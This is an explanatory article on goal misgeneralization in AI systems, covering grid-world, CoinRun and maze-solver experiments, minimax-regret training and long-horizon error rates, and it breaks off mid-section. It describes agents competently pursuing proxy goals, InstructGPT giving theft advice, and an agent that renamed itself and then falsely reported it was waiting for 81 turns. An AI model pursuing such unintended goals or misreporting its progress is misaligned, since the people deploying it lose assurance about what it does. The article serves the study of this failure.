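# Do learned goals stay the same when the environment grows or the task gets longer?

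## What it means for a learned goal to survive a change of scale

Developers usually train an AI system in settings that are smaller, shorter and tidier than those where people later use it. A maze solver practises on small mazes, and a language model on chats and brief tasks. In the larger setting, the system may still do what its designers wanted, or it may no longer perform competently. A third possibility, which researchers call goal misgeneralization, is that the system keeps its skills but pursues a different goal, because nothing in the small setting revealed the difference between that goal and the intended one.

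The question has become pressing because people now give language models tasks that would take a person more than a working day. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They also found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

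### Reward, episode, policy

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical score for the result, called the reward, and changes to score higher next time. Designers write the rule that produces the reward, and they mean the reward to represent the intended goal, which is what they want the system to achieve.

An episode is one attempt at a task from start to finish, such as one maze, one game, or one repair to a program. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps everything the system has observed so far to its next action. People usually deploy the policy without the reward, so there is often no score to correct it if it pursues the wrong goal.

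Distribution shift occurs when a policy is run on a different range of situations than it was trained on, or on the same range in different proportions. Enlarging the environment is an unusual kind of distribution shift, since every wall and corridor in a huge maze may look exactly like those in a small one.

The learned goal is the objective that best explains what the trained system does, including in settings outside its training. The term describes behaviour and does not imply that the system wants anything or that the goal is explicitly represented inside it. Designers often also want to limit how the system pursues its goal, with constraints such as "ask before deleting". Such a constraint may come from training, or it may be present only in a language model's current input.

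### Three ways a setting can grow

The simplest kind of growth is in size, such as a maze with more cells, a network with more nodes, or an inbox with more messages. The agent then encounters familiar objects in different numbers than it did in training, and something that was always scarce may become plentiful.

A task can also take more steps, which gives it a longer horizon. The system's own actions may then carry it into situations that no training episode lasted long enough to reach, as happened to a grid-world agent that had rarely played on after the monsters were gone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists tool calls, tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), clock time and changes to outside systems among the other ways to measure a horizon. It also separates the horizon a task requires from the horizon of an actual run, since repeated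 failures can stretch a job of twenty operations to eighty. If long runs contain more errors than short ones, part of the reason is that errors lengthen runs.

Open-endedness is the third kind of growth and the hardest to measure. The rules of a board game fix the available moves, but an agent with a command line and a company's files has no fixed list of moves and may find ways of reaching its goal that nobody thought to forbid. A constraint about deleting files, for example, has no effect in an environment without files.

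METR's 50% time horizon measures how difficult a task a model can manage, so it belongs to none of these three, although its name suggests the second. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that evaluators estimate how long human experts need for each task, then fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%. It does not measure how long the model runs, and models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide the problems among themselves.

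Difficulty also rises unevenly with task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much easier jump than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A longer time horizon is good evidence that a model's skill has held up on harder work, but it doesn't show which goal the skill serves.

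### Why small-scale training leaves the goal open

A hypothetical robot fetches parcels in a warehouse with ten shelves, one parcel on each. Every trip takes two minutes, and the robot earns a point for each parcel that reaches the packing desk before its deadline. The most urgent parcel is due after 32 minutes, the next after 34, and so on. Under one policy, which serves the intended goal, the robot reads the labels and fetches the most urgent parcel first. Under another, it ignores the labels and clears the nearest shelves first. With ten shelves, the robot finishes in 20 minutes under either policy, before any deadline, and earns ten points every time.

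With a hundred shelves and deadlines still two minutes apart, the label-reading policy delivers each parcel with half an hour to spare and earns 100 points. The shelf-clearing policy drives just as well, but if a parcel's distance is unrelated to its deadline, it delivers about 36 parcels late on average.

Write *R*(π, *e*) for the reward that a policy π earns in episode *e*, and *E*₁₀ and *E*₁₀₀ for the sets of episodes with ten and a hundred shelves. The condition is then

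$$R(\pi_{\text{labels}}, e) = R(\pi_{\text{shelves}}, e) \ \text{ for every } e \in E_{10}, \qquad R(\pi_{\text{labels}}, e) > R(\pi_{\text{shelves}}, e) \ \text{ for some } e \in E_{100}.$$

The difficulty comes from the equality on the left. Training shapes a policy through the rewards it earns, and both policies earn the same rewards here, so a million more ten-shelf episodes would not favor one over the other. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that, for learning systems in general, two settings of a network's internal parameters can both perform well on the training data and still differ on the test data. Which one training reaches depends on the network's inductive biases (the kinds of solution it reaches most readily) and on chance factors such as its random starting values.

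There are reasons to expect those biases to favour the wrong candidate fairly often. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) discusses proxies, which are objectives that correlate with the intended goal in training but may stop doing so later. A proxy may be easier to learn than the intended goal because it relies on simpler features (clearing shelves doesn't require reading labels) or because it is rewarded more often along the way.

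Their best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end. The training levels varied greatly in layout, but this did not help because the coin's position, which would have distinguished "reach the coin" from "go right", never changed. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the result.

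A few ten-shelf episodes with one parcel due after five minutes would also separate the two policies, so the warehouse need not be larger to tell them apart. Growth matters because it tends to break unnoticed links between goal and proxy, but it does not always do so. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of sums with exactly two unknown values, which the model had to ask the user for. It went on to handle three unknowns correctly, but when given a sum with none, it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?". This behaviour fits the goal of asking at least one question before answering, which produces the same behaviour as the intended goal on the larger sums and differs only on the smallest, where there are no unknowns.

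### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues define the failure for reinforcement learning. A policy meets a changed environment and earns little reward there, because it continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward from the intended one. The words "appears to optimize" need some discipline, since with enough ingenuity one can describe almost any behaviour as the pursuit of something. Their formal version therefore compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what the policy saw and did. On the "agent" explanation, something that pursues a reward function produced the record; on the "device" explanation, an unoptimized rule did. Each explanation averages over many candidates, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand, and assigns the record a probability. Goal misgeneralization occurs when test reward is low and, on average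 over the policy's trajectories,

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau).$$

Shah and colleagues drop the restriction to reinforcement learning and add a requirement. Under their definition, which they call provisional, the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, but its behaviour there must be inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other goal. A system counts as capable if a little tuning, through a better prompt or brief extra training, could get it to do the task well quickly compared with learning it from scratch.

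The added requirement matters a good deal when the setting grows, because growth often makes the intended goal harder to achieve. Suppose the warehouse robot can remember only twenty deadlines. Among a hundred shelves, it loses track and falls back on clearing whatever is nearest. It acts capably but gets less reward than it should, and an observer could easily conclude that its goal is to empty shelves, so the case fits Langosco and colleagues' definition. If no quick tuning would get the robot to handle a hundred deadlines, Shah and colleagues would call this a capability failure. Their rule gives the better diagnosis here, since the remedy is more memory. But applying it takes a lot of work, because someone has to try tuning the system to find out whether it could have pursued the intended goal.

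Other capability failures are easy to see. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that partner past every obstacle, although it could observe the negative rewards accumulating. It scored far below zero, whereas an agent that did nothing or acted at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. This difference is the main reason to worry more about a misdirected skill than about a lost one.

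In practice, the evidence for a learned goal is usually less formal than either definition. Langosco and colleagues worked out their two probabilities only for a simple grid-world. For the video games, they proposed a plausible goal and tested it against alternatives. They needed extra experiments to show that "go right" explained the CoinRun agent's behavior better than "go to the tall wall".

### The same small errors over more steps

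A system can also do worse on longer tasks even if its goal and skill stay the same. If each step fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right completes 100 steps without an error 37% of the time. Similarly, an agent with a 0.1% chance of violating a constraint at each step commits at least one violation in about 5% of 50-step runs and 63% of 1,000-step runs. Someone who counted only the runs with a violation would see a thirteenfold increase and might well conclude that the agent had stopped respecting the constraint.

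This is the null hypothesis, which an experiment has to rule out before anyone claims that a goal has changed. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) suggested a version of it for METR's tasks, in which an agent's risk of failure is roughly constant for each minute the task would take a human. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

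A fair test therefore compares violations per step or, better, per opportunity. An agent that must ask before deleting can break the rule only when there is something to delete, which happens more often in a bigger inbox.

Even a rate per step can mislead, because errors in real runs are not independent. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original error typically occurred early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and carried through to later steps. They also describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was located. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", asked the wrong person, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Counting each unproductive step as a separate failure would turn what was essentially one failure into dozens.

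The rate can also rise with length for reasons unrelated to goals. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave an open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple arithmetic in which a 24-step problem was the first half of a 48-step one. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole problem, and in 573 of 800 when another 24 followed. In a replication, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% at the end of a short problem and 13.4% in the middle of a long one. Much of the effect seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

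METR's success curves cannot settle whether the risk of failure per minute is constant. Ord has since concluded that it falls as a task goes on. But Zhao shows that when some tasks are harder than others, a curve pooled over many tasks can suggest a falling risk even if the risk within each task is constant. METR's tasks clearly do vary in difficulty, since its GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that were roughly as long as the agent's time horizon and always failed on another third.

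A constant rate is a baseline that systems need not follow, so a departure from it is weak evidence about goals on its own. The kind of errors the system makes is stronger evidence. If the system has lost skill, its errors should be scattered, or it should get stuck. If working with a hundred shelves brings out a different goal, the late parcels should be the urgent ones on distant shelves, and the robot should still be able to fetch them in time after a little retraining.

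## Grid-world agents given longer episodes or different numbers of objects

A grid-world is a board of squares on which an agent moves one square at a time. Experimenters can see the whole board and count what the agent picks up, so it is fairly easy to tell whether the agent has lost a skill or is using it for the wrong goal. The main demonstrations, from 2022, used small networks far simpler than current systems, but they show clearly how a goal can fail when an episode lasts longer or the numbers of objects change. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have begun to measure what prevents this failure.

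### Shields after the monsters are gone

Shah and colleagues built Monster Gridworld, a 14-by-14 board that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. An apple is worth one point, and a shield is worth none. The monsters chase the agent, which loses a point if it collides with one while carrying no shield. If it has a shield, the collision removes both the monster and the shield. The agent can carry up to ten shields, and it can't simply run away because each monster has a 20% chance of moving twice in a turn. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while any monsters remain and on apples once they are gone.

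The experimenters trained ten agents in episodes of 25 steps, ten in episodes of 100, and ten in episodes of 200. They dropped the best and worst agents from each group and tested each of the other eight in 100 episodes of 200 steps. The agents trained in 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than those trained in 200-step episodes.

During the first 25 steps there are almost always monsters left, so "prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters" lead to much the same behaviour. Later in the episode, a trained agent has often destroyed every monster. An agent trained on 25-step episodes has rarely seen such a board, and it keeps collecting shields it no longer needs. Its training contained the information needed to avoid this mistake, since apples earned points and shields never did. But an agent with the wrong preference still did well in short episodes,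 so training did little to correct it.

In the videos that Shah and colleagues published, the 25-step agent turns partly to apples once the monsters are gone but never switches completely, so its learned goal wasn't only to collect shields. The 100-step agents behaved almost identically to the 200-step ones. With no monsters left, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random, which suggests they were only running into them by chance.

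The 100-step agents' results also rule out the explanation that small errors add up. These agents too had to play for twice as long as any of their training episodes, but they did not show the fault. Their training had included time on a board without monsters, which the 25-step agents' training had mostly lacked. If this difference explains the fault, the 25-step agents should show it even in a 25-step episode that starts with no monsters.

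### When keys stop being scarce

In Keys and Chests, a maze game that Langosco and colleagues adapted, the numbers of objects change instead of the episode length. The agent picks up keys and uses up one for each chest it opens, and only opening a chest earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

The agent needs one key for each chest it opens. The training mazes had fewer keys than chests, so each key let the agent open another chest. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already held, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. The detours gained nothing and delayed the reward, which the training method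 counts for slightly less the later it arrives.

Keys are an instrumental goal, something worth having only because it leads to something else. Reinforcement learning strengthens actions that reward tends to follow, and it makes no separate record of why the reward followed. When unopened chests are everywhere, picking up a key nearly always leads to a reward before long. Training can therefore strengthen key-seeking almost as if the keys themselves were worth points. An agent that had learned the full rule would seek a key only if there were a chest left to spend it on, but in training that condition nearly always held, so ignoring it cost almost nothing. Langosco and colleagues add that keys gave the agent something to pursue more often than chests did. (A useless key also attracts a language model in one of the experiments on long routes.)

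Their CoinRun experiments give some direct evidence that training can attach value to the wrong thing. The training method used an actor to choose moves and a critic to estimate future reward. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible there. The actor had learned a slightly different proxy. When the experimenters made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic gave the highest value to standing just in front of the wall. The actor and critic can therefore learn different proxies within one training run, even though the critic's estimates help shape the actor's behaviour.

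### An agent that changes its own world

Shah and colleagues tested whether these faults disappear if the agent never stops learning. They used Tree Gridworld, a ten-by-ten board with ten trees, where the agent earns a point for each tree it chops down. The agent acts and learns at the same time, with no separate test, episodes or resets. Its moves are as limited as in any other grid-world, but the setting is open-ended in that the task has no set end and the agent's past actions determine which situations it meets.

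With *n* trees standing, and *n* below ten, the chance that a new tree appears in a given step is

$$r(n) = \max\left(10^{-6},\ 0.3 \times \frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right).$$

With nine trees, the chance that a new one appears on a given step is about 29%, so one appears every three or four steps on average. With one tree left, the chance is about 9%, so a new one takes about 12 steps. With none, it is one in a million. The best policy is therefore to chop freely when there are many trees and hold back when there are few.

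The agent began by moving at random and rarely chopped anything, so the board stayed full of trees. At this stage any improvement in chopping brought more reward, and its whole experience fit "chop as fast as possible" just as well as "chop sustainably". Then it learned to cut trees faster than they grew back. It ran on 256 copies of the board and cut down every tree on most of them, after which its reward stayed near zero for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when only one to three were standing, and the trees recovered. By the end it had little tendency to chop until there were at least seven. In other runs the experimenters set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, and the trees never came back.

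The agent may have failed because it lacked knowledge, not because it had the wrong goal, since it couldn't know what an empty board was like until it had made one. This makes Tree Gridworld weaker evidence about goals than Monster Gridworld. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, which explanation is right depends on whether a little tuning would have got the agent to do the intended task. Chopping more slowly surely takes no skill that a fast chopper lacks, but knowing when to slow down may. Either way, continued learning corrected the agent only after the damage was done, and couldn't correct it where the damage was permanent.

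### How much variety is enough

Longer training episodes fixed the shield problem by adding the situation that had been missing. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiments, where the missing situation was a coin away from its usual place, moving the coin in 2% of the training levels helped a lot, and moving it in more of them helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and varied how far the coin could move. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later collected it wherever it was.

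Results in CoinRun need a baseline, because an agent that runs to the right will hit many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a baseline agent got the coin in 55.5% of test levels. An agent trained with the coin always at the end did only 3.63 percentage points better, and that advantage may come from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends better. Shah and colleagues found that their agent scored nearly the same when they made the coin invisible. So an agent can collect the coin in 59% of levels while ignoring it.

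Agents needed more varied training in mazes than in CoinRun to learn the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and when they moved the cheese, the mouse went to the corner anyway. They then placed the cheese randomly within a region around that corner and enlarged the region from size 1 to size 16. As the region grew, the mouse got better at finding cheese elsewhere in the maze, but it kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large. This surprised the experimenters, because by then the corner no longer reliably predicted where the cheese was. The mouse probably kept the wrong goal because, when the region is small, heading for the corner still brings it close to the cheese and only slightly hurts its performance.

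### Training on the levels where the proxy costs most

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) base a theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* on the idea that a wrong goal survives when pursuing it in training loses the agent little reward. They call a level "distinguishing" if pursuing the proxy there can reduce the agent's reward, as when the cheese is away from the corner. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β the larger share in deployment.

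The standard way to train for variety is domain randomization, which draws levels at random from a fixed distribution and adjusts the policy to raise its average reward. Suppose that the reward for a level always lies between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on distinguishing ones, so

$$\text{average loss in training} \ \le\ (1-\alpha)\times 0 + \alpha \times 1 = \alpha.$$

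Real training only gets within some margin ε of the best policy. If α is no greater than ε, a policy that pursues the proxy can fall within that margin. If that policy loses more than *C* on each distinguishing level, its average loss in deployment is more than β*C*. For example, with a margin of 1%, the cheese could be away from the corner in one training maze in a hundred and the corner-seeking policy would still fall within it. If the policy then lost more than half the available points in every deployment maze, its average loss would also be more than half.

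The theorem shows that such a policy exists among the acceptable ones, but not that training will find it. It is still useful for thinking about changes of scale, because situations that are rare in training can become common when the environment grows or episodes get longer. Agents rarely see a board without monsters in 25-step episodes, but they see one for much of a 200-step episode. The parallel is loose because the theorem is about levels rather than steps, but the danger is similar.

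Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is to stop relying on the average. The regret of a policy on a level is the difference between the reward it earns there and the reward that the best possible policy would earn:

$$\text{regret}(\pi, \text{level}) = \max_{\pi'} \text{reward}(\pi', \text{level}) - \text{reward}(\pi, \text{level}).$$

Minimax-regret training tries to minimize the agent's largest regret on any level. A second program, the adversary, searches for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the mazes with the cheese away from the corner have the highest regret, so they dominate training even if they were rare at first.

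The second theorem shows that this works in the ideal case. When the agent can see the whole level, one policy can in principle be optimal on every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum loses at most ε on any level, and therefore at most ε on any mixture of levels it meets later.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried having the adversary look for levels where the reward is lowest. Under most training distributions, about 80% of the levels it stored were mazes in which the mouse couldn't reach the cheese. The agents learned almost nothing from these mazes and failed even on ordinary levels. An impossible maze has zero regret, because even the best policy scores zero there, so an adversary that seeks high regret wouldn't favor it.

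#### Results against ordinary randomized training

In practice the adversary has to estimate regret, and it cannot search every level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two kinds of adversary. PLR⊥ stores the highest-regret levels it has found and replays them, while ACCEL also makes small edits to its stored levels. To estimate the best possible reward on a level, an adversary used either the highest reward that any version of the agent had earned there or the exact answer from a program that solved the maze. The exact answer represents better estimators than are available for most real tasks.

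All three environments use 13-by-13 grids. In one, the cheese is usually in the corner. In another, it is usually on a dish, and the proxy goal is to go to the dish. The third is a version of Keys and Chests in which ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

Agents trained with ordinary randomization pursued the proxy until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing in the corner mazes and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in the dish mazes. Below these thresholds, the agents still did well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy, so they had kept their skills. In the corner mazes, all the regret-based methods produced the intended behaviour when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The best combination, ACCEL with exact regret, was robust in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to one distinguishing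 level in 100,000.

Much of this gain can't be achieved by training longer. In the dish mazes, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training gave less protection than most of the regret-based methods gave in 200 million. The regret-based runs took roughly twice as much computing time per training step, which seems a modest increase for the added protection.

The exception is Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary randomization when it had to estimate the best possible reward from experience. When chests are few, an agent rarely earns a high reward by luck, so the highest reward on record is well below what is possible, and the estimated regret is too small on the levels that matter most. This result is troubling because Keys and Chests is the most complex of the three environments, and this kind of estimate is usually the only one available.

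Another limit would remain even with better estimates. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) points out that once the agent reaches the lowest achievable bound on its regret, the adversary only offers levels where no further improvement is possible, so learning on the other levels stagnates. This can happen when the agent cannot see the whole level, because even the best policy then has some unavoidable regret.

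The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can produce, which is its most important limit for a change of scale. When no distinguishing levels appeared in training, Abdel Sadek and colleagues could still prevent misgeneralization, but only by allowing edits that moved the cheese or changed the numbers of keys and chests. Someone had to think of varying those features, and the reward had to be correct when they varied. An adversary restricted to 25-step episodes that begin with five monsters could hardly produce the long stretch without monsters that exposed the wrong goal.

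### Were these cases built to fail?

Rohin Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralization, and that the examples are therefore little evidence of how likely it is in practice. Shah has recalled that Monster Gridworld needed quite a bit of adjustment before it gave clean results. At first the agents learned to run away from the monsters and left the shields alone, so the team made the monsters faster. In other versions the agents wandered about without much planning, perhaps because apples and shields were so plentiful that planning brought little benefit. Tree Gridworld was supposed to have shields too, but the team removed them because it couldn't get an agent to learn the task.

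These adjustments made the agents need shields and become competent at getting them. They don't invalidate the result, because an agent has to be competent before it can show a misdirected skill. But because of them, the experiments show only that the failure is possible, and give almost no evidence of how often it happens.

Some of the same doubt applies to the 2025 results. In the dish mazes, Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the agent the dish's position on six separate input channels and the cheese's on only one, to get a clearer failure. When they gave the dish a single channel too, even ordinary training was fairly robust with few distinguishing levels. A threshold of 1% or 10% therefore depends on the environment and how the agent perceives it, and it would be a mistake to use either figure as a safety margin elsewhere.

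Shah and colleagues found two of their examples in systems that other projects had trained, without changing the training. One is the agent that followed a partner to coloured spheres in the wrong order, though they did choose the misleading partner for the test. The other is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, and which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative even when that was harmful, because its training contained few harmful questions. However, OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness first, so the ratings may have favoured such answers, in which case the fault was in the reward.

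Neither of these examples involves a longer task or more objects. The closest case is Gopher's redundant questions, where only the number of unknowns changed. Shah recalls that the first attempt worked, which makes it harder to dismiss the whole group as the result of patient tuning, but a single prompt-based example is still weak evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of AI risks, still explains goal misgeneralization with the coin experiment, which shows how much the subject has relied on a few demonstrations.

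In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it appeared to rely on colour more than shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* tested more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and found that they had learned to detect the object through one arbitrary colour channel. Retraining with the same procedure but a different random seed could change which object an agent preferred.

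A more systematic survey, Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), suggests that learned goals nevertheless follow some regularities. Brown and Young trained agents in 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object of a given colour and shape, then tested them in mazes with two objects. They ran through the available combinations instead of searching for ones that fail. Their main behavioural analysis covers 108 agents, each tested on all 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes that no agent had trained on. Although training had not taught the agents how to choose between two objects, their choices could be predicted by giving each object a single score for each agent. In about 90% of held-out pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

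Shape usually affected these agents' choices more than colour did, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues' results had suggested. The survey shows that an agent's preferences in a new setting can be orderly even when its training didn't determine them. It doesn't measure how often goals go wrong, because there is no intended choice between two unfamiliar objects.

Most of the agents trained in two stages, with a different target in each. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for colours and shapes that no longer earned any reward. When the two targets shared a feature, the agent's preference for it grew stronger and the agent learned less of a preference for the new feature, so reversing the order could change the final preferences considerably. Brown and Young kept the mazes the same size throughout. If preferences also persist when developers train first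 on small tasks and then on larger ones, a proxy learned in the small tasks could survive training on the larger ones, particularly if it still earns some reward there.

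## Maze solvers trained on small mazes and tested on large ones

Brown and Young kept their mazes at one size, but other researchers have tested networks on much larger mazes than they were trained on. These networks receive a picture of the whole maze, with the start in green and the finish in red, rather than moving through it as the cheese-seeking mouse did. They return a picture with the route in white and everything else in black. One network trained only on tiny mazes solved every test maze up to eleven times as wide. Yet it seems to have learned a different rule from the one its designers intended, and testing it on larger mazes of the same kind could not have revealed the difference.

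The mazes come from *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues, 2021). A program starts with a grid of closed cells, moves at random from each cell to an unvisited neighbour, removes the wall between them, and backtracks when it has nowhere new to go. The finished maze has no loops, so exactly one route joins any two cells. Schwarzschild and colleagues found each solution with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, and counted a network's answer as correct only if every pixel was right. The network is therefore meant to find the shortest path, which in these mazes is also the only path.

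### Running the same layers for longer

Each layer of these networks passes information only between neighbouring positions in the picture. A network with a fixed stack of layers therefore can't connect two points that are too far apart. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) avoids this limit by using a recurrent network, which applies one block of layers repeatedly. After training, the experimenters can run the same block more times on a bigger maze. The first gains in size were modest, from 9 by 9 training mazes to 13 by 13 test mazes.

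With many more passes, though, the answers got worse. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, called this "overthinking" and made two changes to prevent it. The earlier network received the maze only once, so errors could build up in its internal record of the problem. Their network receives the maze again at every pass. If *x* is the picture of the maze and φₖ is the network's internal state after *k* passes, then

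$$\phi_k = r(\phi_{k-1}, x), \qquad \text{answer} = h(\phi_m),$$

where *r* is the repeated block, *h* turns the final state into a picture, and *m* is the number of passes.

Bansal and colleagues also changed the training. For part of the training score, they ran the block a random number of times, treated the partial result as a new starting point, and scored the answer after a further random number of passes, with at most 30 passes in total. The network's method couldn't depend on the number of passes already run, so it had to learn steps that would improve a partial answer at any stage.

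With both changes, networks trained on 9-by-9 mazes solved about 97% of 59-by-59 mazes. Without the change to training they solved 83%, and without the repeated input they failed. The best networks solved 74 of 100 mazes measuring 201 by 201, and got a single pixel wrong in 20 of the others. Bansal and colleagues also show a network solving an 801-by-801 maze with 20,000 passes. When they erased a network's internal state partway through, or replaced it with the state from a different maze, the network recovered and solved the maze in its input.

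Some training runs do worse. Esteves, Vasco and Melo (2024), in *NeuralSolver*, repeated the recipe with ten random seeds and averaged 91% on the 59-by-59 mazes, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. Nine nearly perfect runs and one that failed on most mazes would produce roughly those figures. Their own design averaged 100%.

Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues (2026) surpassed these scores in *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*. They trained a network with about 10,000 adjustable parameters, compared with 784,000 in Bansal's, on the same kind of 9-by-9 mazes, and it solved all the 201-by-201 test mazes. For mazes without loops, generalizing from small mazes to large ones is close to a solved problem.

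Why extra passes help some networks and harm others is a question that Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, studied directly. They used equilibrium networks, which search for a fixed point, an internal state *z*\* that another pass would leave unchanged:

$$z^* = f(x, z^*).$$

Anil and colleagues call a network path independent if it ends up behaving the same way whatever state it starts from. For example, repeatedly replacing a number *z* with (*z* + 1)/2 leads towards 1 from any starting number, so extra passes only bring the result closer. Repeatedly replacing *z* with *z* + 1 gives a result that depends on the starting number and the number of passes. Across many networks, they found that those with greater path independence tended to do better on harder problems. Two of their fixed-point networks, trained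 on 9-by-9 mazes, scored 99.88% and 100% on 25-by-25 mazes.

### Changing something other than size

*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the success of these networks means they had learned to find the shortest path through a maze. It uses the best recurrent network from Bansal and colleagues and the best fixed-point network from Anil and colleagues.

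Knutson and colleagues first confirmed the results for size by testing the networks on 100 mazes at each of ten sizes, from 9 by 9 to 99 by 99. With 3,000 passes, the recurrent network solved every maze. The fixed-point network was nearly perfect on the smaller mazes but less accurate on those larger than 59 by 59, and increasing its passes from 1,000 to 3,000 made no difference.

That weakness may be partly due to limited memory. The program that searches for the fixed point stores only a limited number of earlier states. Knutson and colleagues found that with the limit at 40, which appears to have been the original setting, the network failed on every 49-by-49 maze. When they raised the limit to 1,000 for their tests, the same trained network did much better. So at least some of its trouble with large mazes was a capability failure, and nothing suggests that it was computing a different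 function there.

In these two networks, a settled internal state was not a reliable sign of a correct answer. The fixed-point network's state always settled, even on large mazes that it got wrong. The recurrent network's state rarely settled. On 49-by-49 mazes, it ended up alternating between two points in 98 of 100 cases, yet the network's answers were still right.

In every training maze, the start was a dead end, with one open neighbour. When Knutson and colleagues allowed starts with several open neighbours, accuracy on 9-by-9 mazes fell from 1.00 to 0.72 for the recurrent network and from 1.00 to 0.94 for the fixed-point network. Accuracy fell further with each additional neighbour. These mazes were no larger than the training mazes, and enlarging them hardly changed the failure rate.

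The researchers then opened extra walls at random, creating loops and so more than one route through the maze. They counted any shortest valid path as correct, but both networks' accuracy still collapsed as the number of loops rose. Running the recurrent network for more than 30 passes, which had helped on larger mazes, didn't improve accuracy.

### Filling dead ends by hand

In the recurrent network's wrong answers, the loops stayed white. Loops also stay white in dead-end filling, an old method for solving mazes on paper. A dead end is an open cell with only one open neighbour. The method is to fill in every dead end except the start and the finish, then repeat with any new dead ends this creates until none are left.

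Here are two tiny mazes, in which S is the start, G is the finish and lines join neighbouring cells with no wall between them:

```
No loop                 One more wall removed

S - A - B - G           S - A - B - G
    |   |                   |   |
D - C   E               D - C - E
```

In the left-hand maze, D and E are dead ends, so the algorithm fills both. This leaves C with only A as an open neighbour, so C is now a dead end and the algorithm fills it too. A still has two open neighbours, S and B, and B still has A and G, so the filling stops. The cells left white, S, A, B and G, form the shortest path.

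In the right-hand maze, only D is a dead end. After D is filled, C still has two open neighbours, A and E, and E still has B and C, so the filling stops. The answer has six white cells: S, A, B, G, C and E. The shortest path is still S, A, B, G, but dead-end filling cannot choose between going straight from A to B and going through C and E, because it does not measure path length.

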